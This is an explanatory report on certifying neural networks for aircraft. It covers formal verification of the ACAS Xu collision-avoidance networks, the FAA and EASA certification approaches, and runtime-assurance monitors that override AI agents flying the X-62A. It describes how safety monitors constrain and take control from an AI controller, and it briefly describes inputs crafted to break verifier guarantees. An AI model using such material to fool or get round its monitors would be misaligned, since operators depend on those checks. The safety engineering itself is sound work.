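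The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, mostly calculates limits on what each unit can output, and splits into cases only when those limits are too loose. In the example above, b is the larger of 0 and 2x − 2, so it is always at least half of 2x − 2, which is x − 1. Then y = x − b is at most 1, which proves the property without splitting into cases. The "half" is a slope that the tool can choose, and it adjusts such slopes throughout the network to get the tightest limits. The newer tools are much faster largely because these calculations run well on graphics processors.

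The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Network size alone is a misleading measure of how hard verification is, because the size of the input region also matters. Some of the VGG-16 questions involve changes to a single pixel, while others involve changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers (a newer type of image network) have only about 70,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. They classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

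Even when researchers train networks specifically to be easy to verify, some questions about them remain unsettled. In one group of 60,000 questions, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 with 1,000 seconds for each, including 14% of those about the worst network. Training networks this way also makes them less accurate. On small photographs in ten categories, one network was right 84% of the time, but the tool could guarantee its answers for only 66% of the test images against brightness changes of 2 steps out of 255. For changes of 8 steps, the equivalent network was right 57% of the time and had guarantees for 35% of the images.

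The competition does not include large language models. Its text problems use a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, and a separate model first converts the sentences into lists of numbers. Proofs about the classifier do not cover that separate model.

It is also hard to specify what should be proved about a network that takes camera images as input. The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "the intruder is close and on the left" as a range of numbers, but nobody can list all the images that show an aircraft on the left. The competition includes one way around this, for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading, so engineers can again state properties in terms of position. However, the proof then covers only generated images, and the real camera may produce others.

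### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Every property so far concerns a single output from a single network. A real encounter involves a series of outputs, and each turn changes the next input and may change which network is used. In property 3, the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting at the speeds stated, and ACAS Xu issues one advisory per second. The network will never output "clear of conflict" in that situation, but a turn would come too late to help.

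In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the motion of both aircraft, is safe. They favoured the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and immediately, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

The analysis worked backwards from the collision. It defined a near mid-air collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and divided all such situations into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, it calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the network would have given the advice that led there. It repeated this step second by second. If no earlier positions remained, no encounter could end in that collision.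 If the positions reached a distance of ten nautical miles, where the system switches on, the analysis had found an encounter that begins normally and ends in a collision. To keep the number of situations finite, it rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then replayed any collision it found on the original networks without rounding.

The search usually found a collision in under a minute. In one case, the system commands a slow aircraft to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still can't get out of the way in time. That looks more like a limit of the system's range than an error in a network's output. In a worse case, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commands a turn that takes it back in. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to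 the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The two values mean the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input scale, and Bak and Tran suspect that this caused the failure.

Random simulation would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking, and only about seven ended in a collision. The aircraft was flying no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those seven, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. A simulation that compares the number of collisions with and without the system can also show a net reduction without revealing encounters in which the system causes the collision.

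Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. Under their assumptions, the version with rounded inputs always prevents a collision if the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is around the speed of sound, and few uncrewed aircraft fly so fast. Checking this case took 32 minutes. A second proof, which took about a minute, covers only one pair of slower speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Both proofs apply only to the rounded version, although an operator could choose to fly it.

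The properties that Katz and colleagues proved may all be true of a system that still allows collisions, so Bak and Tran's findings don't contradict them. Katz and colleagues had themselves said it remained to be verified that following the networks' advice prevents collisions. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the tables, so their results don't show how many of the collisions come from the compression.

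### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then adding 1 again gives 16,777,216, while adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A different chip or a new version of the software may add the same numbers in a different order.

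The differences are tiny, but an attacker can search for inputs where they matter. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that violated robustness claims a verifier had supposedly proved. They also built networks designed to make another type of verifier give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) goes further and argues that verification should cover the deployed network, with its particular precision and order of operations, instead of an idealised version, because people rely on the deployed one.

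The verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error during the search and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the exact conditions on one fixed software setup before it can overrule a proof. The organisers concede that borderline cases may still give different results on another setup.

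Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, vibecheck, was built over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes questions with known answers to catch mistakes. In aviation, a verifier whose results replace tests would need at least as much evidence that it is correct.

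For ACAS Xu, rounding is probably a smaller problem than the choice of properties. An engineer can require a margin, for example that the right advisory wins by more than the largest possible rounding error, so that rounding cannot change the answer. Bak and Tran's method mostly avoids the problem because it runs the network instead of reasoning about its formulas, but the computer that runs it must do arithmetic the same way as the aircraft's computer.

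### Combining proofs with a fallback

There is still a good case for verification. The proof of property 3 shows that, apart from rounding errors, 42 networks cannot output "clear of conflict" for any head-on approach in the stated range. No number of simulations could have shown this. The proof also holds against an attacker, because it covers every input in the region, including those an attacker would choose. It doesn't help if the attacker feeds the system a false position for the intruder aircraft, since the network would then give advice suited to the false position instead of the real one.

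In runtime assurance, a simple program detects inputs left uncovered when a proof fails or runs out of time, and hands over to a more trustworthy system. With inputs like those of ACAS Xu, checking whether a situation lies inside a proved region takes only a few comparisons. The program can check present speed and distance, but Bak and Tran's proofs also assume that the intruder will keep flying straight, which no monitor can confirm.

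Boniol and colleagues describe a version of this called a safety net, in which the aircraft also carries the parts of the table where the network is known to be unreliable and uses them there instead of the network. The networks that replace one 944 MB table need about 0.5 MB on their own, but at least 65 MB with the safety net.

Their own solution uses no neural network. They turned each table into a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart of yes-or-no questions that stores identical parts only once. It takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB, and they checked the resulting program against every entry in the table. On average, it also ran faster than the networks on every computer used for the comparison. However, the diagrams keep only the chosen advisory, not the scores ACAS Xu needs to weigh several intruders against each other, so for now this version can handle only one intruder at a time.

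That solution depends on having the table. The designers of ACAS Xu had calculated an answer for every situation on the grid before anyone trained a network, so they had an exact table to compress, to check the network against and to fall back on. A network that recognises a runway in a camera image has no such table, so its developers need other kinds of evidence to get it certified.

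## A cruise-altitude adviser: certifying a trained model for aircraft

Collins Aerospace, a US maker of aircraft electronics, has built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company took it to the FAA to find out how a manufacturer could get a trained model certified, and the two agreed on what evidence would be acceptable. Agreement was easier because bad advice about altitude does little harm. Neither the FAA nor its European counterpart, EASA, has settled what evidence would be enough for a model whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

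### A function chosen because little can go wrong

An airliner generally burns less fuel the higher it flies, but early in a long flight it is too heavy to use the highest levels efficiently, and a strong headwind can cancel the gain. The best altitude therefore changes during the flight. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, which uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. As with ACAS Xu, engineers already knew how to do the calculation, so Collins could presumably run the old algorithm to get correct answers for training and testing.

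Collins wanted to test the certification path itself rather than develop a new capability, Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a business-aviation conference (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). A low-risk function was ideal for that purpose. A poor recommendation wastes some fuel or gives the crew a little extra work, and the pilot can ignore it. The function therefore counts as DAL D, the lowest level at which a failure has any safety effect.

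### What the FAA approved

The FAA has no special regulations for machine learning. When an applicant's design is too new for the usual ways of showing compliance, the FAA and the applicant can work out a suitable method for that design and record it in an Issue Paper. The design must still meet the existing safety rules.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's architecture, its intended use and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how engineers selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings they used for training. It ended with test results to show that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

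Ford says the work with the FAA took more than a year. It ended in an approved Issue Paper that applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax any requirement on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

The FAA approved a means of compliance, which is a list of acceptable evidence. A manufacturer still has to produce that evidence and get the equipment itself approved. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the project showed manufacturers can certify machine learning under existing processes. Neither they nor Evans mentions a certified product that contains the network, and it is unclear whether one has followed.

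Both accounts also come partly from the applicant, since Cofer and Ford work for Collins. Neither account gives the size of the network, the number of test cases or the accuracy the network had to reach, so another company could copy the outline of the submission but would not know the standard it had to meet.

### Why conventional software assurance does not fit

DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software, relies on traceable links between requirements, code and tests. Suppose one requirement is that the adviser must never recommend an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling. In conventional software, a programmer writes a line that compares the two numbers, and a tester tries an altitude just above the limit. An auditor can then trace the requirement to that line and its test. The auditor can also start from any line and trace it back to a requirement, which is how reviewers find code that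 no requirement calls for.

A neural network has no such line. Its code only does arithmetic with the weights, and would look much the same in a network that recognises cats. The values of the weights make it a cruise adviser. Each weight can affect many recommendations, and no single weight represents the ceiling. Part of the written specification is missing too, because the developers express much of what they want through training examples.

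Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, causes a different problem. If no test enters a conventional program's branch for flights with one engine out, the coverage figure shows the gap. In a network, every input passes through all the units, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

The two-unit network y = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2) shows how little full coverage guarantees. A test at x = 1.5 runs every line and activates both units, and the output is 0.5, below a limit of 0.9. But at x = 1 the output is 1, which breaks the limit, and the coverage figure doesn't reveal this. Testers could count combinations of active and inactive units instead, but there are usually far too many to test.

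DO-178C requires structural coverage only at Level C and above, and the same is largely true of tracing requirements down to the code. Collins avoided the parts of the guideline that fit neural networks worst by choosing a Level D function. That was sensible for a first attempt, but the case therefore offers little guidance on how a more critical network could satisfy those parts.

Ford is less concerned about the mismatch. He argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however they have implemented it. He also argues that a trained network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. He is right about determinism, which makes tests repeatable, but for untested inputs reviewers still have to rely on statistics or, with small networks, on formal proof.

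### EASA's answer: assurance of the learning

EASA examines how the model was made as well as how it performs. It calls this learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the learning process. The aim is a model that meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The model must also be robust and generalise to inputs that were not in its training data.

EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report with a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, sets out the steps. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through testing. A trained model needs a second descent and ascent, because its developers first train and check it on one computer and then move it to another. The result looks like a W. For a function like the cruise adviser, the steps would be roughly these:

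1. Engineers decide which requirements the model has to meet, for example how far its recommendation may be from the best altitude, and for which aircraft weights and weather.
2. They collect and check the data.
3. They choose the type of network, the training method and the measure of error.
4. They train the network.
5. They check the trained network against its performance targets.
6. They convert it into a program for the aircraft's computer.
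7. They test that program on the aircraft's computer and integrate it with the rest of the system.
8. They verify the data and the learning process independently.
9. They check the original requirements, first for the model and then for the system around it.

The conversion in step 6 is easy to overlook. Developers often train a model on powerful machines, using software unsuited to a flight computer, so they have to convert it, and the converted network may round numbers differently. EASA wants them to document every change and show that it has not made the model worse. If they later change the hardware or software the model runs on, they have to work out which evidence to produce again.

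Step 2 does part of what written requirements do in conventional software. Developers must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and verify that their data qualify. They must keep separate sets for training, validation and testing, and show that the data suit the conditions in which the model will operate. They must also record the whole path from raw data to the finished model. If the model gave bad advice in strong tailwinds, an investigator could then look up which flights it was trained on and whether any had strong tailwinds. This would not identify the faulty rule, but it could help narrow the search for the cause.

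Providing data is likely to be much harder for cameras than for a cruise adviser. Jean-Guillaume Durand works at Joby Aviation, an air-taxi developer that uses machine learning to detect obstacles, recognise terrain and navigate without GPS. He told the same conference as Ford that developers have to prove that the training data represent everything the aircraft will meet, including weather, lighting and geometry. He called this hard but manageable. However, the list of relevant conditions has no obvious end, and developers can check only for those someone has thought of.

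### How much data a guarantee takes

EASA also asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model may do in service than in its tests. The simplest such limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the model has an unknown true error rate p, and testers measure an error rate p̂ on n independent samples. Then the chance that the two differ by ε or more is at most

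2e^(−2nε²).

To know the error rate to within 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point) with 99% confidence, the testers need this chance to be no more than 0.01:

2e^(−2n × 0.001²) = 0.01, so n = ln(200) / 0.000002 ≈ 2.65 million.

Each further decimal place multiplies the number by a hundred. An estimate to within 0.00001 would take about 26 billion samples.

The inequality requires independent samples, and in cruise, readings taken one second apart are almost identical. A recorder that logs one reading per second reaches 2.65 million readings in about 740 hours of flight, but they are not independent. If each flight counts as one sample, a thousand aircraft each making five flights a day would need about a year and a half to collect 2.65 million samples.

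Other developers have far less data. Jon Damush of the avionics company uAvionix told the conference that a camera system for spotting other aircraft had been trained on more than 17,000 encounters in the air. If testers reserved that many independent encounters for testing, they could use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the error rate only to within about 1.2 percentage points.

The inequality is pessimistic because it has to hold for any error rate. If testers expect an error rate near 1%, a standard approximation gives about 66,000 samples for the same precision. If they only want to show that the rate is below 0.1%, about 4,600 samples without an error are enough for 99% confidence. But a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has almost no chance of getting through 4,600 samples without an error, so this method works only for very good models.

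Testers must also use data that played no part in choosing the model. Training picks one network from an enormous number of possible ones, and some of those will do well on the training data by luck. Allowing for this means multiplying the 200 inside the logarithm by the number of possible networks. A network with 13,000 weights, about the size of one ACAS Xu network, has 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings if each weight takes 32 bits. The required number of samples then rises to about 144 billion. Finer measures of a model's complexity give smaller numbers, but often not small enough to be useful. A separate test set avoids the problem, provided that developers don't keep adjusting the model until it passes.

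Even a good bound covers only the conditions from which the samples came, so it does not apply to a new type of aircraft or a route with unfamiliar weather. It also limits only the average error, so an error rate of 0.1% could mean that the model is wrong every time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of flights.

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement describes MLEAP, a two-year research project the agency commissioned to find concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and Numalis studied how to assess generalisation, how to tell whether data are complete and representative, and how to test robustness.

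### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA separates two kinds of explainability by audience. Development explainability is for engineers, certifiers and investigators, who want to know why the model behaves as it does and whether they can justify that behaviour. Operational explainability is for the people who use the output, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

A pilot who sees a recommendation to climb 4,000 feet might want to know that the wind is better up there, and how much fuel the climb should save. An engineer investigating a bad recommendation needs the exact inputs, the model version and perhaps a measure of how strongly each input influenced the result.

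Developers can choose a more interpretable model, extract approximate rules from a network, or use heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. None of these gives a complete account of a large network. A heatmap may show that the runway influenced a vision system's output without showing whether that output was correct. When developers cannot fully understand a model, EASA expects them to add other safety measures.

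EASA also wants systems to record data in operation, for monitoring and accident investigation. The records matter most when an explanation has failed, because if the crew followed a plausible but wrong explanation, the recorded inputs may be the only way to find that out.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. That question would have been worth asking about Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds.

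### Where the rules currently stop

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it makes some decisions or takes some actions under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention. The cruise adviser would presumably be Level 1. These levels are separate from the DAL, so a Level 1 system can still be dangerous if pilots depend on its advice.

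For now, EASA does not accept applications in which any trained component is DAL A or B. Trained components must also have learned before installation, from examples with known answers (offline supervised learning). Developers cannot get a lower assurance level just because the model is a small part of a larger system.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has set almost the same limits. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the August 2025 draft of what should become the common standard for machine learning in aviation. The draft covers models that are trained offline by supervised learning and don't change in use, whether in crewed aircraft, uncrewed aircraft or air traffic management. Developers must still analyse the hazards first, and they cannot use the standard if the analysis gives a level above DAL C.

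That limit protects people only if the hazard analysis is right. Boeing rated MCAS as Major, which corresponds to DAL C. A similar mistake in the analysis of a trained model could bring the model within the standard even though its failure might destroy the aircraft.

A more basic reason to stop at C is that developers of a trained model generally expect some errors. Rushby's argument for conventional assurance was that careful development makes software more likely to contain no dangerous faults at all. The SAE and EUROCAE presentation says that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also treats safety as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error, so a "correct" model is one whose errors stay within the permitted rate. More careful development may reduce the error rate, but Rushby's argument no longer supports a claim of one failure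 in a billion hours.

The August 2025 draft left out information security. *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, from the US aerospace industry association AIA, objects that the standards work covers unintentional errors but not attacks. AIA wanted the working groups to add security immediately so that the first edition could support approval of systems that are both safe and secure. The committee approved a security subgroup in July 2025, but the subgroup's first task was to identify the gaps. Human factors were also out of scope and have their own subgroup.

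Nearly all of the European framework was still unfinished in autumn 2026:

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing trained models | Draft; publication target moved from June to 31 December 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA's general requirements for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Published November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still to come in September |
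| Second NPA | Application of those requirements to particular areas of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Guidance on Level 3 and further AI techniques | Proposed version published June 2026; comments closed 12 August |

A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA publishes for comment before it changes its rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for the second NPA, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described it as future work in September of that year. Until it has rules, EASA uses the concept papers as guidance for handling early applications. In the proposed Issue 3, EASA (2026) adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

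ED-324 has taken longer than planned. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and left the committee with about 1,800 comments to address. The committee's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft and gives the same December target for separate reports on information security and human factors. Supporting material, including example uses, has a target of June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EASA expected its first formal approvals of machine-learning applications by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities lists its publications and research but mentions no such approval.

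### Standards first or applications first

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as top-down and the American one as bottom-up. EASA began with a roadmap in 2020 and set out general objectives before approving any application. The FAA began studying the subject around 2021–2022, held technical meetings with industry, and published a roadmap in 2024 that favours existing processes where they work. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk functions and with models that no longer learn once installed.

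The two approaches overlap, since EASA also handles early projects case by case and both agencies take part in the work on ED-324. They differ on which evidence matters most. EASA puts much of its effort into the learning process. The FAA has complained that ED-324 concentrates on development and includes too little about the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, the confidence in its output, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

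Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A developer can follow every step of the W and still end up with a poor model. Measurements reveal this, but they are reliable only if the samples represent real flights. To check that, an inspector has to look at how the developer collected the data.

Published standards let a manufacturer know what the regulator expects before it spends years on a design, and they hold competitors to the same requirements. They also help a regulator resist an applicant who argues that its own product is a special case. But they take time to write, and they may set detailed rules for systems that hardly anyone has built. Manufacturers may then find that some requirements are impractical and that others don't address the real problems.

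Starting with applications avoids some of this. Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA and now works for Northrop Grumman, contrasts building from concrete examples with trying to regulate every possibility in advance. Collins got its agreement in little more than a year, while the committee behind ED-324 has been working since 2019. Collins had an easier task, because it needed an answer for one harmless function and the committee is writing rules for a whole industry. Still, the FAA and Collins had to decide what a real submission should contain, and could do so without waiting for a general theory.

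Ryan also says that the FAA wants industry to help teach the regulator. This may be unavoidable with a new technology, since manufacturers have most of the expertise. But a regulator that learns from applicants needs to know enough to notice when they are wrong, and the FAA did not with MCAS. Certifying a cruise adviser is a low-risk way to gain some of that knowledge, although it may not prepare the FAA to certify functions that could seriously hurt people.

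Manufacturers mainly fear having to satisfy both systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers include Collins, Airbus Helicopters and Leonardo, warn that duplicate certification could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and want each agency to accept the other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. If the FAA accepts ED-324, having that common standard would help most.

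It would still leave out DAL A and B. Durand proposes protecting critical functions with a form of runtime assurance, in which hardware and software around the model detect its failures, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. This could limit the harm from a bad output even when nobody can show that bad outputs are rare enough.

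## An AI-flown fighter aircraft: safety limits enforced by conventional software

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for flight-control experiments. In September 2023, machine-learning agents flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Nobody had proved that the agents were safe, so conventional software monitored whether the aircraft stayed within its limits and could take control from them. Two pilots sat in the cockpit as a further backup. Durand's proposal for critical civil functions follows the same principle.

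### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. Developers trained agents in a simulator by reinforcement learning, rewarding good results so that the agents gradually changed their behaviour to earn more rewards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one agent that switched between several policies, each specialised for a different part of a fight. At the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

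Those simulated fights had no rules against breaking the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the developers added structural limits before the agents flew a real jet. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents, then had to pass tests in a more detailed simulation and on real aircraft hardware. Shield AI expected an agent to win more than 90% of its offensive matches and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of its defensive ones. The rules required breaking off the fight below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

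Agents from four developers first flew the X-62A in December 2022, with simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions no major problems but some differences from the simulations. For example, pilots complained that Shield AI's agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training.

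Defense News (2024) reports that engineers often changed an agent between flights and sometimes loaded new software while the jet was in the air. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that the 21 flights came before the dogfights, but the official count covers December 2022 to September 2023, so it appears to include them.

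The encounters with the crewed F-16 lasted two weeks. The X-62A first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their combined closing speed, which would put them little more than a second apart. The pilots in the X-62A switched between agents to compare them. They could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

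### What the published results leave out

Officials declined to say how often the AI won, and DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said the results were classified. However, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not make clear whether he meant the flights or the simulations.

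The safety results are also limited. Kohler reports that the pilots never used the switch in the dogfights, but not how often the automatic limits intervened, or how often an agent broke a training rule without endangering anyone. Even if no pilot took over in any of the 21 flights, that would show with 95% confidence only that a takeover is needed on fewer than about 13% of flights. This calculation assumes the flights were repeated trials of one program, but there were several agents and the engineers kept changing them.

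The team also lacked proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon's statement that the team trained and tested agents for compliance with safety requirements "in advance of formal verification methods". Hefron said the dogfights were meant to show that such agents can be tested safely in air combat. The flights are much stronger evidence for that than for the safety of the agents themselves.

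The X-62A has a set of "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, this software monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, says a trip can be disconcerting because things still seem to be getting worse for a moment. He also says every flight counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

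James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, says in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that the school wanted such strong protection because machine-learning algorithms are hard to scrutinise and may act differently when given the same task twice. A fixed network is deterministic, as Ford said of the cruise adviser, but this does little to reassure a safety pilot because no two dogfights produce exactly the same inputs.

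### How runtime assurance works

In runtime assurance, a simple, verified program called the monitor supervises the primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that the monitor requires no information about how the primary controller works. It needs only the aircraft's state and, in many designs, the controller's proposed command.

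One common design repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The AI proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. Starting from that predicted position, the monitor calculates what would happen if the backup took over, for instance by levelling the wings and pulling up.
4. If the backup would keep the aircraft within all its limits and bring it to a condition it can hold, the monitor lets the AI's command through.
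5. Otherwise the monitor sends the backup's command instead.

If S is the set of states from which the backup can still succeed, the rule is

u = u(AI), if the predicted next state is in S
u = u(backup), otherwise.

If the aircraft starts in S, every command the monitor allows keeps it in S, so the backup is always available, whatever the AI proposes.

The software must check that the aircraft can stay within its limits, as well as that it is within them now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. They call the set of states that break no limit the constraint set. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which the system can remain within the limits.

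This kind of switching is called the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states the rule in essentially the form above. The X-62A's safety trips work similarly, but they hand control to a person after stabilising the aircraft.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on F-16s applies the same idea with a human as the primary controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

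For civil aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, sets out a framework for runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for a function that is complex or lacks the usual evidence. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the FAA, Boeing, the German Aerospace Center and elsewhere explain the reasoning behind the standard. With runtime assurance, a manufacturer could concentrate its most rigorous work on the monitor and the backup, which are usually much simpler than the AI. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers needn't verify these parts again when the AI changes. This is a large advantage for a programme that rewrote its agents between flights.

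### When the monitor must act

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and the backup can pull up with 4 g of net turning acceleration, about 39 m/s². (A pilot would feel nearly 5 g, because the wings also have to support the aircraft's weight.) The aircraft follows an arc with radius

R = V² / a = 200² / 39.2 ≈ 1,020 m.

Before it is level, it loses

R(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m,

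or roughly 140 m. If it takes a second to detect the danger, roll the wings level and build up the pull, the aircraft loses another 200 × sin 30° = 100 m. The monitor therefore has to act at about 240 m above the ground, plus a margin for errors.

With a margin of 60 m, the monitor would act at 300 m. At 400 m it could let the AI keep diving for one more second. At 200 m the aircraft would still be flying normally, but it would be outside the safe set and the backup could no longer prevent a crash.

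A single fixed height would not suit every dive. At 300 m/s and the same angle, the aircraft needs about 460 m, and at 200 m/s in a 60-degree dive it needs about 680 m. The 10,000-foot floor that Shield AI describes, about 3,000 m above whatever reference level the team used, made these calculations unnecessary by keeping the dogfights high. An aircraft that must fly low in combat cannot use a limit that high.

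A larger margin protects against more errors but also interrupts more flying that would have been safe. One way to soften the interruption is to blend the two commands instead of switching suddenly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that does this:

u = (1 − λ) × u(pilot) + λ × u(backup).

The weight λ is close to 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Tests on the X-62A in September 2024 covered five flights and 14 test points, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter was also designed for AI controllers, but no AI flew the aircraft in these tests.

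The filter kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and out of a forbidden area marked on the map. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter. The filter also began to act while the aircraft was still fairly far from the floor, which Singletary and colleagues list as one of its limitations.

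They report complete success, but the measured load on the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Although the filter capped the command at 4 g, the real aircraft's load overshot the command, which cannot happen in the filter's simplified model. The overshoots were harmless, and an extra margin would remove them, but they show that a filter can satisfy its mathematical guarantee while the aircraft breaks the limit.

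### Where the guarantee stops

Hobbs and colleagues warn in their tutorial that the guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model. In the dive above, battle damage or a heavy load might reduce the pull-up from 4 g to 3 g. The recovery would then take about 45 m more height, using up three quarters of the margin. Engineers can design the monitor for the weakest pull-up they consider possible, but it will then interrupt healthy aircraft earlier than necessary.

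Faulty sensors are just as serious. If the altitude reading is 100 m too high, a monitor set to act at 300 m will act at a true altitude of 200 m, which is too late. A false reading can also trigger an unnecessary recovery, much as one faulty sensor triggered MCAS.

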